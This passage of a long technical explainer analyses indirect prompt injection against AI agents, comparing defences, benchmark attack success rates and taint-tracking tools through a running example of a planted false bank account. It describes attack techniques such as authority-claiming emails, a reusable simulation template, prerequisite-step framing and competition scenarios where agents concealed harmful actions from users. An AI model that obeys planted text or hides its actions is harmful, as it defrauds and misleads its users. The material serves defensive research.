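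Two other methods combine marks with training. StruQ, from 2024, uses special tokens to separate the instructions from the data, and trains the model to ignore any instruction in the data. SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, uses preference optimization. When an input contains an injection, the developer trains the model to prefer an answer that does the real task over one that follows the injection.

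*Origin Is All You Need* compares several defences, including SecAlign, on LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model. SecAlign reduced the success rate of four sets of attacks from 17–33% to 0–7%. But the model still has to learn from examples that the mark matters, and the rest of the network treats the marked words like any others.

### Building the source into the network

A network first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers representing it. The word "pay" has the same embedding whether it comes from the employee or a web page. Any difference between the two has to come from the surrounding tokens, such as the role tag, which may be thousands of tokens away.

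*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two embeddings, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. It keeps the original embedding for instructions. For data, it splits the original into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Every token of a web page is therefore marked as data from the first layer onwards, and the model needs no additional parameters.

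The ASIDE paper fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none of them attacks. It then tested the models by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of an input. A model scored well if it followed the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the same models using delimiters and an explanatory prompt.

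The effect on attacks was smaller. Averaged across models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. An older method, which adds a learned list of numbers to the embeddings instead of rotating them, made almost no difference in the same tests, so marking every token evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will use the mark.

*Origin Is All You Need* goes further by restricting how information flows from one source to another. The application assigns every token to one of four "rings". Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions, ring 1 for the model's own output, ring 2 for the user and other trusted content, and ring 3 for untrusted external content. The network adds a learned embedding for the ring to each token's ordinary embedding and also uses the rings in its attention mechanism.

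Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. For each token i, it computes a score for every earlier token j, and converts the scores into weights that determine how much information i receives from j. The new design adds a term to the score:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two tokens, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the tokens' rings. Before the final stage of training, the designers set B to zero for most combinations of rings, but to a large negative number, −δ, whenever a token in ring 1 or 2 would receive information from ring 3. The network converts scores to weights with an exponential function, so the −δ term multiplies the ring 3 token's unnormalized weight by e^(−δ). If δ were 10, the weight would shrink by a factor of about 22,000. An attacker can't change the planted text's ring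 by rewording it.

With this design, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B on each of the four sets in the comparison. Fine-tuning the same model on the same examples without the new components left success rates of up to 8.6%. Two other methods use full access to the model's weights to search for an effective attack. Each succeeded about half the time against the undefended model and less than 2% of the time against the model with the new design.

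When the researchers turned off the attention term in the finished model but kept the ring embeddings, between 68% and 90% of attacks succeeded, so the finished model depends on the attention term. This doesn't show that embeddings alone could never be enough, because the model was trained with the attention term and had little need to learn another way to resist attacks.

A bigger question is how the application can assign the right ring. In the examples used for the final stage of training, the planted instruction is in ring 3 and the document around it is in ring 2. Whoever prepared the examples could label them this way because they had inserted the instruction themselves. A harness that fetches the supplier's page can label the text only by its address, which is the same for a planted instruction as for the rest of the page.

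The harness could put the whole page in ring 3, but the design suppresses everything there, including legitimate facts, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. This would protect the assistant from the stranger's line and the false account number, but the assistant would also lose the delivery times and payment terms it was supposed to look up. If the harness put the page in ring 2 instead, the assistant could read the terms, but the stranger's line would get the same treatment as the user's own words. To put only the line in ring 3, something would first have to recognize it as an attack, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

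The paper's test of usefulness does not settle this, because its 805 open-ended instructions do not require the model to extract facts from a fetched page in ring 3. The new LLaMA model answered those instructions about as well as the original. The researchers suggest splitting external documents into trusted and untrusted rings, or combining milder suppression with a separate detector.

ASIDE and *Origin Is All You Need* both assume that the application labels text correctly. That is reasonable when an email program always treats the body of an email as data, but less so when an employee copies part of the supplier's page into the chat, because the harness will label the stranger's line as the employee's text. *When Context Gets Root* points out that a model trained to respect privileged tags gives more influence to whatever is inside them, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement.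 The more faithfully a model follows labels, the more an attacker gains from mislabelled text. Labels must also be correct when the harness uses them, outside the model, to decide what to allow.

### What a perfectly read label would leave open

Suppose the harness labeled every token correctly, and the model always represented the label accurately and never obeyed an instruction from a tool. The stranger's line would then have no effect, but the assistant would still copy the false account number into its note.

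The ranking that Guo and colleagues define does not cover this case. In their formula, a source affects the outcome only by giving instructions, which narrow the acceptable responses. An account number is not an instruction, so there is no conflict for the ranking to resolve.

The training method of Wallace and colleagues does not work for the false account number either. They taught their model to answer as if the planted text were missing, which works for a planted order because the rest of the page is still a good source for the answer. Without the false account number, the model would have no account number to report. To train the model to leave the number out, a developer would have to know that it was false or train the model to leave out every account number it finds online.

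A model can follow the rule that it may use tool output but never obey it, and still act on the false account number. The employee asks the model to pay the supplier, so the stranger only has to pass off another account as the supplier's.

Many orders can also be rewritten as statements. A page could include the statement that the supplier's customers confirm new account details by sending a copy of their last invoice to a certain address. This claim might even be true, and it is relevant to an assistant whose task is to complete the supplier's procedures. If the assistant treats the claim as true, its user's request gives it a reason to send the invoice.

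A model that refused to act on any procedure it reads about would fail at a lot of ordinary work. For example, a genuine supplier may ask customers to put a reference number on each payment, and the employee would want the assistant to do that. Wallace and colleagues saw their rule against following any instruction on a web page as something to refine later.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. Early injections could be plain commands in a Wikipedia article. As models got better at resisting those, attackers began surrounding their requests with plausible context.

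OpenAI describes an email that outside researchers used to attack ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring and lists tasks, some of them routine. It then claims that the recipient's assistant is fully authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research their emails for information about a new employee process.

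A model that perfectly separated tool text from user text would refuse to obey the instructions in the email. But much of the email's persuasive effect comes from its false statements that the meeting took place, that the company has this process, and that the assistant has permission. Because the user had asked for information about such a process, a model that ignored the instructions but believed these statements might still conclude that submitting the details was part of what the user wanted.

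Claims of permission are a special case. A model can know that an email has no power to grant permission, so it could discount such a claim from the label alone, just as it would discount an order. It can't discount a claim about how the company handles new employees that way, because emails are a normal source of that information.

A web page might influence a model without giving a command or stating anything false. Ye and colleagues speculate that an enthusiastic product page could make a model more enthusiastic itself, and so more likely to recommend a purchase. They have not tested this, but it would follow from their account of role confusion if the tone of a page can affect how a model represents its own character. Unlike the effect of the false account number, this one might disappear in a model that kept its roles strictly apart.

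Some developers put a filter between the agent and the outside world to separate malicious text from ordinary text. OpenAI writes that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also limits what an agent can do after someone has misled it.

Neither a filter nor a model could detect the false account number on the supplier's page by reading more carefully, because the missing context that would expose it, such as the account number on last year's invoices, is somewhere else.

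## How often planted text succeeds

Developers train their models to ignore planted text, such as the line addressed to AI systems on the supplier's page, and some now publish figures on how well this works. The published rates for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, range from about 3% to 52% because the tests count different things.

### What an attack success rate counts

The simplest attack success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. Another version is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a scenario is one task with a place to plant text.

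The success rate per attempt can differ widely from the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic describes giving an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The per-attempt rate is useful for estimating how many of a thousand scattered attempts will succeed, but someone worried about a persistent attacker with a single target needs the per-scenario rate.

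An average can also hide where the successes are. Anthropic ran the same kind of test on 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, but every success was in the same scenario, which works out to about 15 successes in 200 attempts, or 7.5%.

The success rate also depends on the attacker. Some tests replay a fixed list of attacks, while others use an adaptive attacker, who sees how the model responds and revises the text. The rate also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its safeguards, such as a filter that inspects tool results before the model uses them.

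### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, held a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

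Each scenario was a conversation already under way, with one gap for the participant's text in a place an outsider could plausibly control. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the gap was in the body of a marketing message. The participant had to get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply hid that action from the user. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the concealment. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users mostly see only the final reply, and the log of tool calls is too long to inspect.

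Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Without the concealment condition, Gemini's rate would have been about 16%, because roughly half of its harmful actions came with a reply that failed to conceal them. Participants could try a text several times before submitting it for judging, and the 3.2% rate counts all of those tries. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

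Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. A stranger editing a supplier's website would know neither, so the rates should not be read as real-world frequencies. But they average over every participant's attempts, including the clumsy ones, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on an internal copy of the arena. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

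Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models to see how well they carried over from one to another. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant will read a page can therefore develop the text against the most resistant model available and have a fair chance against the rest.

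### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

A defence that stops every attack in a test set can still fail against a new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

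In the automated attacks by Nasr and colleagues, software repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better candidates. In one version, a language model suggests changes to earlier candidates. In another, the software also uses the scores to train the attacking model. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

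One of the defences was spotlighting, the method of marking untrusted text that Hines and colleagues had tested at Microsoft. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks for agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

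One planted text that beat prompt sandwiching described the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help here because the attacker's step looks like part of that request.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, for some methods, access to the model's internals. Their 95% success rate therefore doesn't predict how often a stranger would succeed by editing one web page without getting feedback. But it undermines the original evidence for the defences, because defences that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list failed almost completely against these attackers.

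Fixed lists also go out of date. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two earlier injection tests for the same reason.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on that older benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, which was new in late 2025. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

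If every attempt succeeded with the same probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.047, the chance of at least one success is about 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported figure is a little lower for ten attempts and far lower for a hundred.

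Differences between scenarios would explain the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and that each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. A single attempt would then succeed 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7% of the time on average. Ten attempts would succeed at least once in 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34% of all scenarios. A hundred attempts would succeed at least once in nearly every vulnerable scenario, or about 63% of all scenarios.

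Real scenarios surely vary more than this, and other mixtures would fit three figures just as well. But under any explanation of this kind, few scenarios have a success rate close to the 4.7% average. Some tasks are much safer than the average suggests, while in others a persistent attacker is almost certain to succeed. An operator usually can't tell beforehand which kind a task is.

The scenarios that survived may also be less secure than they look. If each attempt on a scenario had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the scenario would survive a hundred attempts about 90% of the time.

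Later results also show repeated attacks succeeding less often than they would if attempts were independent. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, whereas independent attempts would have made success practically certain. In the coding scenarios in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 card, the success rate was 0.56% per attempt. At that rate, 200 independent attempts would break about 67% of scenarios, but the attacker broke 13 of 40 (32.5%).

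### The laboratories' figures for 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI added injection results to the system card for its three GPT-5.6 models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, which made indirect attacks about 75 times as likely to succeed.

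Other tests of Sol gave quite different results. Anthropic included Sol in a comparison on a newer Gray Swan benchmark, built from 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models. OpenAI reported Sol's results on a larger version with 1,810 attacks. OpenAI also gave Sol a browsing task in which it could find a simulated message board full of instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. These instructions are also planted text, although OpenAI treats the task as a test of communication between agents.

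| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker (TechRepublic) | Average success | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | One attempt | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Message board (OpenAI) | Runs in which the model followed the instructions | 52% |

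OpenAI revised the message board repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is no more typical of ordinary use than the 3.77%.

Even the ranking of models depends on the test. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the smaller GPT-5.6 models did slightly better than Sol, with attack success rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's comparison, the order was reversed, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

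GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, resisted attacks much better than Sol. OpenAI reports that the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI uses an automated attacker both to train the model and to run this evaluation, so an outside test is especially valuable. On the Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol.

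Both results show a large improvement, but the attacks can't have been equally effective. If each attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time on average, at least one of 15 attempts will succeed in at most about 3.2% of cases (15 × 0.21%). Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%, so each attempt must have succeeded at least 0.57% of the time on average.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on the 1,130-attack set. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5% for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, and 16.5% for the best model from another company. The attacks come from a fixed set, so the 15 attempts do not represent an attacker who learns from each failure. The 2.0% also can't be compared with Astra's 8.5%, because the sets of attacks differ and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 without additional safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version of Astra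 with its safeguards on.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model resists prompt injection better than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it did as well or better on every injection evaluation reported, but does not present this as an unqualified improvement.

### Has anyone solved the problem for browsers?

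The Claude Opus 5 card reports that no attacks succeeded when Anthropic tested the model in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, who are hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called this a big deal, given that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

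The zero applies to the model with what Anthropic calls auto mode, as The Decoder also points out. Auto mode has two parts, and an attack has to get past both. Probes inspect tool results and flag content that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Those successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, in which more than 40% of attempts worked.

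The zero seems to be mostly due to auto mode. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. For Claude Opus 4.8, the count dropped from 81 to one. This is encouraging because an operator can add such safeguards to a model that is easy to mislead. Safeguards have also improved quickly. In an earlier Anthropic browser test with an adaptive attacker, the existing safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, and a new version reduced it to 1.4%.

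Still, 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If auto mode failed in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a test of 129 would show no failures about one time in 20. The 1,290 attempts reduce the uncertainty less than 1,290 independent attempts would, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

It is also unclear from the card whether the red-teamers could refine their attacks against auto mode. Anthropic describes its browser evaluation as adaptive, but an attacker who had adapted only to the model would have had no reason to write text that gets past the probes. Nasr and colleagues found a similar problem with most of the defences they broke, which had excellent results against attackers who had not prepared for them.

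Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding tests that VentureBeat describes, even without safeguards. But in the Claude Opus 5 card, attacks on the later Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios when it could reason at length before acting, and in 38 of 40 when it couldn't. The scenarios and the attacker may have changed between the two tests, so a success rate of zero is best read as a result only for the attacks tested.

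The evidence shows only that one company has made its browser products resist every attack in a demanding internal test, which is a narrower claim than the headline. An attacker now needs better texts than the ones in that test to succeed against those products, and it is not yet known whether anyone can write them.

### Attacks on the live web

Attackers already use prompt injection outside laboratories and contests. A Google study of crawled web pages found 32% more malicious cases of prompt injection in February 2026 than in November 2025. The security company Forcepoint has also documented payloads (the working parts of attacks) that it found on live pages.

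These findings measure how often people plant text. A crawler can find an instruction on a page, but it can't detect whether an assistant later opened the page and obeyed. A 32% rise also doesn't show how common the attacks are, since it could be from 100 pages to 132 or from a million to 1.32 million.

A test by Zscaler, another security company, is closer to the invoice example. Of the 26 models tested, 4 (15%) made a fraudulent payment. This is a share of models, not of attempts or scenarios. A company normally relies on one assistant, so its risk depends on whether that assistant resembles the 4 models that paid or the 22 that didn't, and on how well those 22 would resist a second, better text.

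### What a low rate supports

When a good test runs the same attacks on two models under the same conditions, the model that falls for fewer of them is probably the better choice for a buyer. The rate also helps operators plan. If an assistant meets 1,000 attacks in a year and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, its operator should expect about two successes. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about agents that process thousands of outside texts a day.

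The average success rate is much less useful for judging the risk from one page that an assistant has just read, because the attacks in a test vary in quality and the average includes all the weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that those attacks had originally broken. At least half worked again, even though these models had some of the lowest average rates in the competition. If the stranger's line on the supplier's page is one of the effective ones, its chance of success could be above 50%, even against a model with an average rate of 0.5%.

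The rate also covers only cases where an attack is present. To estimate the chance that a particular note is wrong, the colleague paying the invoice would also need to know how often strangers tamper with pages like the supplier's, and what happens when the planted text is a false statement. These tests were not built to measure the effect of false statements. In the competition, the harmful action had to be clearly against the user's wishes, such as hiding an urgent email. On the supplier's page, a tester would count the attack as a failure if the assistant ignored the line addressed to AI systems, even if it saved the false account number.

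## Why a model's authorship does not certify what it writes

Another reason the colleague paying the invoice might trust the account number is that it comes from a note the company's own assistant wrote. The harness has tagged the note as the assistant's output, and we can suppose that no outsider can write to the place where the harness stores notes. The payment would still go to the stranger, even though the colleague would be right about all of this.

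The argument against relying on such a tag goes like this:

1. A model's output depends on everything in its context window.
2. Some of that text may be planted.
3. No known method guarantees that the planted part made no difference to what the model wrote.
4. The mark "written by our model" is the same whether it made a difference or not.
5. The mark therefore cannot tell the two cases apart.

The model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, so the output depends on all of it. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, and the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) both note that marking the boundary between trusted and untrusted text does not stop the model from using both. The dependence can be very slight, as when most words on the supplier's page could be removed without changing the note.

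An operator can avoid planted text by giving the model only material that no outsider could have influenced, but then the model can't read the supplier's website or most email.

The claim about guarantees is easier to dispute. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that benchmarks can't provide a guarantee because they can't show that no attack succeeds, and proves theorems instead. One theorem covers a harness that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the model first reads untrusted text. Under certain assumptions, including that each injection triggers a single call, planted text then can't make the agent leak anything it would not have disclosed anyway.

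This holds even for a very gullible model, because the harness enforces it. But the theorem restricts only the calls the model can make, not what it writes. Dongol also analyses a design with two models, in which one plans without ever seeing untrusted content and the other, which is isolated, answers questions about that content. An injection can then only corrupt an answer, but a corrupted answer about the account number is enough for the stranger's attack to succeed.

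### Two identical notes

The assistant would save the same note, "Payment within thirty days, account 4417", whether the supplier's website is intact and 4417 is the supplier's account, or the supplier banks elsewhere and the stranger has put 4417 on the page. A payment based on the note would reach the supplier in the first case and the stranger in the second.

The two notes have the same words, the same role tag and the same author. If the harness signed its notes, both signatures would be valid. Any check that receives only the note and its tag or signature gets the same input both times, so it must give both notes the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

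The same point can be put in terms of probability. In the earlier calculation, the supplier's own website counted as evidence for a number because fraudsters mostly put false numbers elsewhere. The assistant's authorship does not work that way among the assistant's own notes. If 2% of them contain a false number, and all of them have the mark, the probability that a marked note is false is

(0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.02,

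which is what it was before anyone looked at the mark.

The mark still has other uses. If the harness maintains it accurately, it shows that the stranger did not write the note directly into the company's files. It can also record which model wrote the note, so the colleague knows which test results apply.

In another version of the story, the page gives the supplier's real account, 4417, but also contains the stranger's line addressed to AI systems, which the model ignores. The note is the same again. So even knowing that the model had read planted text would not show whether that text affected the note.

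To find out whether text a model read influenced what it wrote, someone would have to know what the model would have written without that text. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) makes this precise for computer systems in general. An inspector can check some security rules, such as a rule against sending anything over the network after reading a file, by looking at a single run. A rule against influence can't be checked this way, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in another.

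### Noninterference and the useful summary

The standard name for the absence of influence is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a machine that several users share. Let w be the sequence of all commands that the users give, and let p(w) be the same sequence without the commands from a certain group. Let out(w) be what some other user sees after the sequence w. The group does not interfere with that user if

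out(w) = out(p(w)) for every sequence w.

In other words, the user sees the same thing whether or not the group did anything. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, the commands create, change or delete a file. If they don't interfere with a user, no one can use them to change what that user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, it will always appear to that user not to exist.

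Security researchers have often applied the idea to secrets, requiring that what the public sees should not depend on secret data. It applies to integrity as well. Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, describe this form as trusted output being independent of untrusted input. For a model M that receives a trusted request t and an untrusted page x, it becomes

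M(t, x) = M(t, x′) for every request t and every pair of pages x and x′.

The output stays the same whatever the page contains. Models' outputs are usually partly random, so the equals sign here means that every possible output has the same probability in both cases.

A useful summary has to violate noninterference. Suppose the supplier changes its payment term from thirty days to sixty. An assistant that satisfied noninterference would write the same summary before and after the change, so at least one of the summaries would be wrong. The assistant can satisfy the rule only by ignoring the page. Better training therefore can't remove the page's influence from the note, because the employee asked for a note based on the page. Dongol also considers noninterference too strong for a useful agent.

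*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a weaker standard, which requires an agent's decisions to depend only on the "task-relevant content" of untrusted data and to stay the same under irrelevant manipulation. This would exclude the stranger's line. It would not exclude a false account number, because the employee asked for the account number and it is therefore relevant to the task.

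Dongol compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and tool restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. For example, suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who orders the assistant to send the calendar gains nothing, because a genuine request would have got it too. But the attacker does gain something by getting the assistant to include a password reset code, because the reference agent would never send one.

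Dongol's framework covers leaks, not misdirected payments. If its comparison were applied to payments, the false account number would not count as an effect of the injection, because a model that never obeyed the page would copy it too.

Some systems come with a proof of noninterference. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), FIDES has one for one fixed type of agent loop. FIDES labels data by how far it may be trusted and checks the labels before each tool call. Systems of this type protect an action by refusing untrusted data when the tool is called. They do not show that a model's note is independent of the untrusted data the model read. *The LLMbda Calculus* adds that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those relaxations most closely.

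### Copying, paraphrase and choices that leave no words behind

An account number copied unchanged from the page into the note is easy to trace, because a search for the digits finds both copies. If "net 30" on the page becomes "payment within thirty days" in the note, a search for one phrase won't find the other, though a reader can still see the connection.

Sometimes injected text only causes a model to leave something out, so the output contains no trace of it. Suppose the page also says that the supplier has already confirmed its new bank details with every customer by phone. The assistant might normally have advised the employee to call the supplier, but after reading this claim it omits that advice from its note.

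*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines these two forms of influence for agents. Explicit propagation occurs when a later action contains part of the untrusted text, word for word or in meaning. Implicit influence occurs when the text changes whether the agent acts, or which action it takes, without appearing in the action. The definition of implicit influence compares two runs, like noninterference. The text influenced an action if replacing the text with neutral text would make the action disappear or change. The paper also describes asynchronous reuse, in which one session stores the text and another acts on it. Either form of influence can occur across sessions, as in the invoice example.

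In one of their cases, a research assistant reads a page with a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in its memo, reworded in an analyst's style. The memo reveals the patient's illness and treatment without repeating the note's wording. In another, a poisoned search result claims that a compliance rule requires sending all results to an outside server first, and the agent uploads its research instead of running its code. Cai and colleagues present this as influence without a trace in the data. The example does not fully fit that description, because the server's address appears in both the search result and the upload, where an ordinary text search would find it. The missing advice to phone the supplier leaves no matching text to search for.

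Programmers have long used taint tracking to follow untrusted data through ordinary software. The tracker marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, then does the same to whatever the program computes from that data. TaintDroid, for example, did this for smartphone apps. Taint tracking works because a program's steps are explicit. The tracker can identify which memory location a value came from and which condition the program tested before choosing a branch.

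A language model has no such visible branches, because its choices happen in the network's arithmetic. A tracker that followed this arithmetic exactly would taint nearly every word the model wrote after opening the page, including words the page did not change. One that looked only for matching text would miss paraphrases, as well as choices the page influenced without its wording appearing in the output.

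### Tracing influence after the fact

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that tries to reconstruct how untrusted text influenced an agent's actions. It works after the agent has finished, from a log of the tool calls, stored notes and the model's written reasoning. To detect copying, NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to each untrusted text as it arrives and looks for that code in later actions. It also measures how much wording the text and the action share. To detect paraphrasing, it converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares the lists. It splits long pages into pieces so that one planted sentence doesn't go undetected among hundreds of harmless ones.

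If none of this finds a match, NeuroTaint looks for implicit influence. It replaces the untrusted text with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. The model makes this judgment without the agent being rerun, and it also scores its own confidence in the answer.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they built on 20 existing agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text was meant to influence a later action. In the other half, the agent might read untrusted text before acting, but the text was not meant to affect the action. NeuroTaint raised 203 alarms, of which 187 were correct, and missed 13 of the 200 cases of influence. The researchers compared it with FIDES, which they describe as treating any path from an untrusted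 source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of influence.

| Evidence needed to find the influence | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied words or codes | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Similar meaning, including text stored for later | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| A small part of a long text | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| A changed choice | 40 | 37 | 17 |

FIDES also raised 106 false alarms, compared with 16 for NeuroTaint. The comparison somewhat favors NeuroTaint, because its developers designed the benchmark and because FIDES is meant to block risky actions, so it can reasonably stop an action without proving that the page influenced it. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. In the other 16, it found 108 of 160 cases.

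Even so, the experiment shows that software can detect a good deal of influence that leaves no matching words, though this is far from a guarantee. The researchers fixed the scenarios before comparing the tools, so no attacker could keep rewriting the text until NeuroTaint missed it. Nasr and colleagues used that kind of repeated rewriting to break defences with excellent published results.

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the agent's output resembles the untrusted text only because both are about the same topic. When two independent texts look alike, their wording gives a tracker little basis for deciding whether one influenced the other.

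Even perfect tracing would not show which of the two identical notes to trust. The number came from the supplier's page both times, so the tracker would correctly report the same influence for each. The answer depends on who put the number on the page and whether it is the supplier's real account number.

### The translator who follows no orders

Paraphrasing makes a note only partly safe. When the assistant writes the note in its own words, the next session doesn't see the attacker's original wording, so an attack that depends on exact phrasing will often fail. A command left out of the note also can't steer the session that reads it.

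But a paraphrase is supposed to preserve the facts. A translator who never follows instructions in a document might be given a supplier's letter in which a stranger has replaced the account number and added a request that she certify the new one. She translates the request as part of the letter and certifies nothing. She also keeps the new account number, because an accurate translation has to include it. If the company pays that account, it loses its money, even though she did nothing wrong. A certificate of her skill and honesty would cover only her translation, and the letter was altered before she received it.

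Rewording can even make a planted instruction more persuasive. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a page tells the agent to forward all emails to an outside archive. The agent rewrites this as a recommendation to copy in the archiving service "per best practice", which looks to a later reader like the agent's own professional advice.

### When the answer is one bit

A developer could limit the assistant to very short answers. If it may only reply yes or no, it can't pass on an account number, a link or a new instruction.

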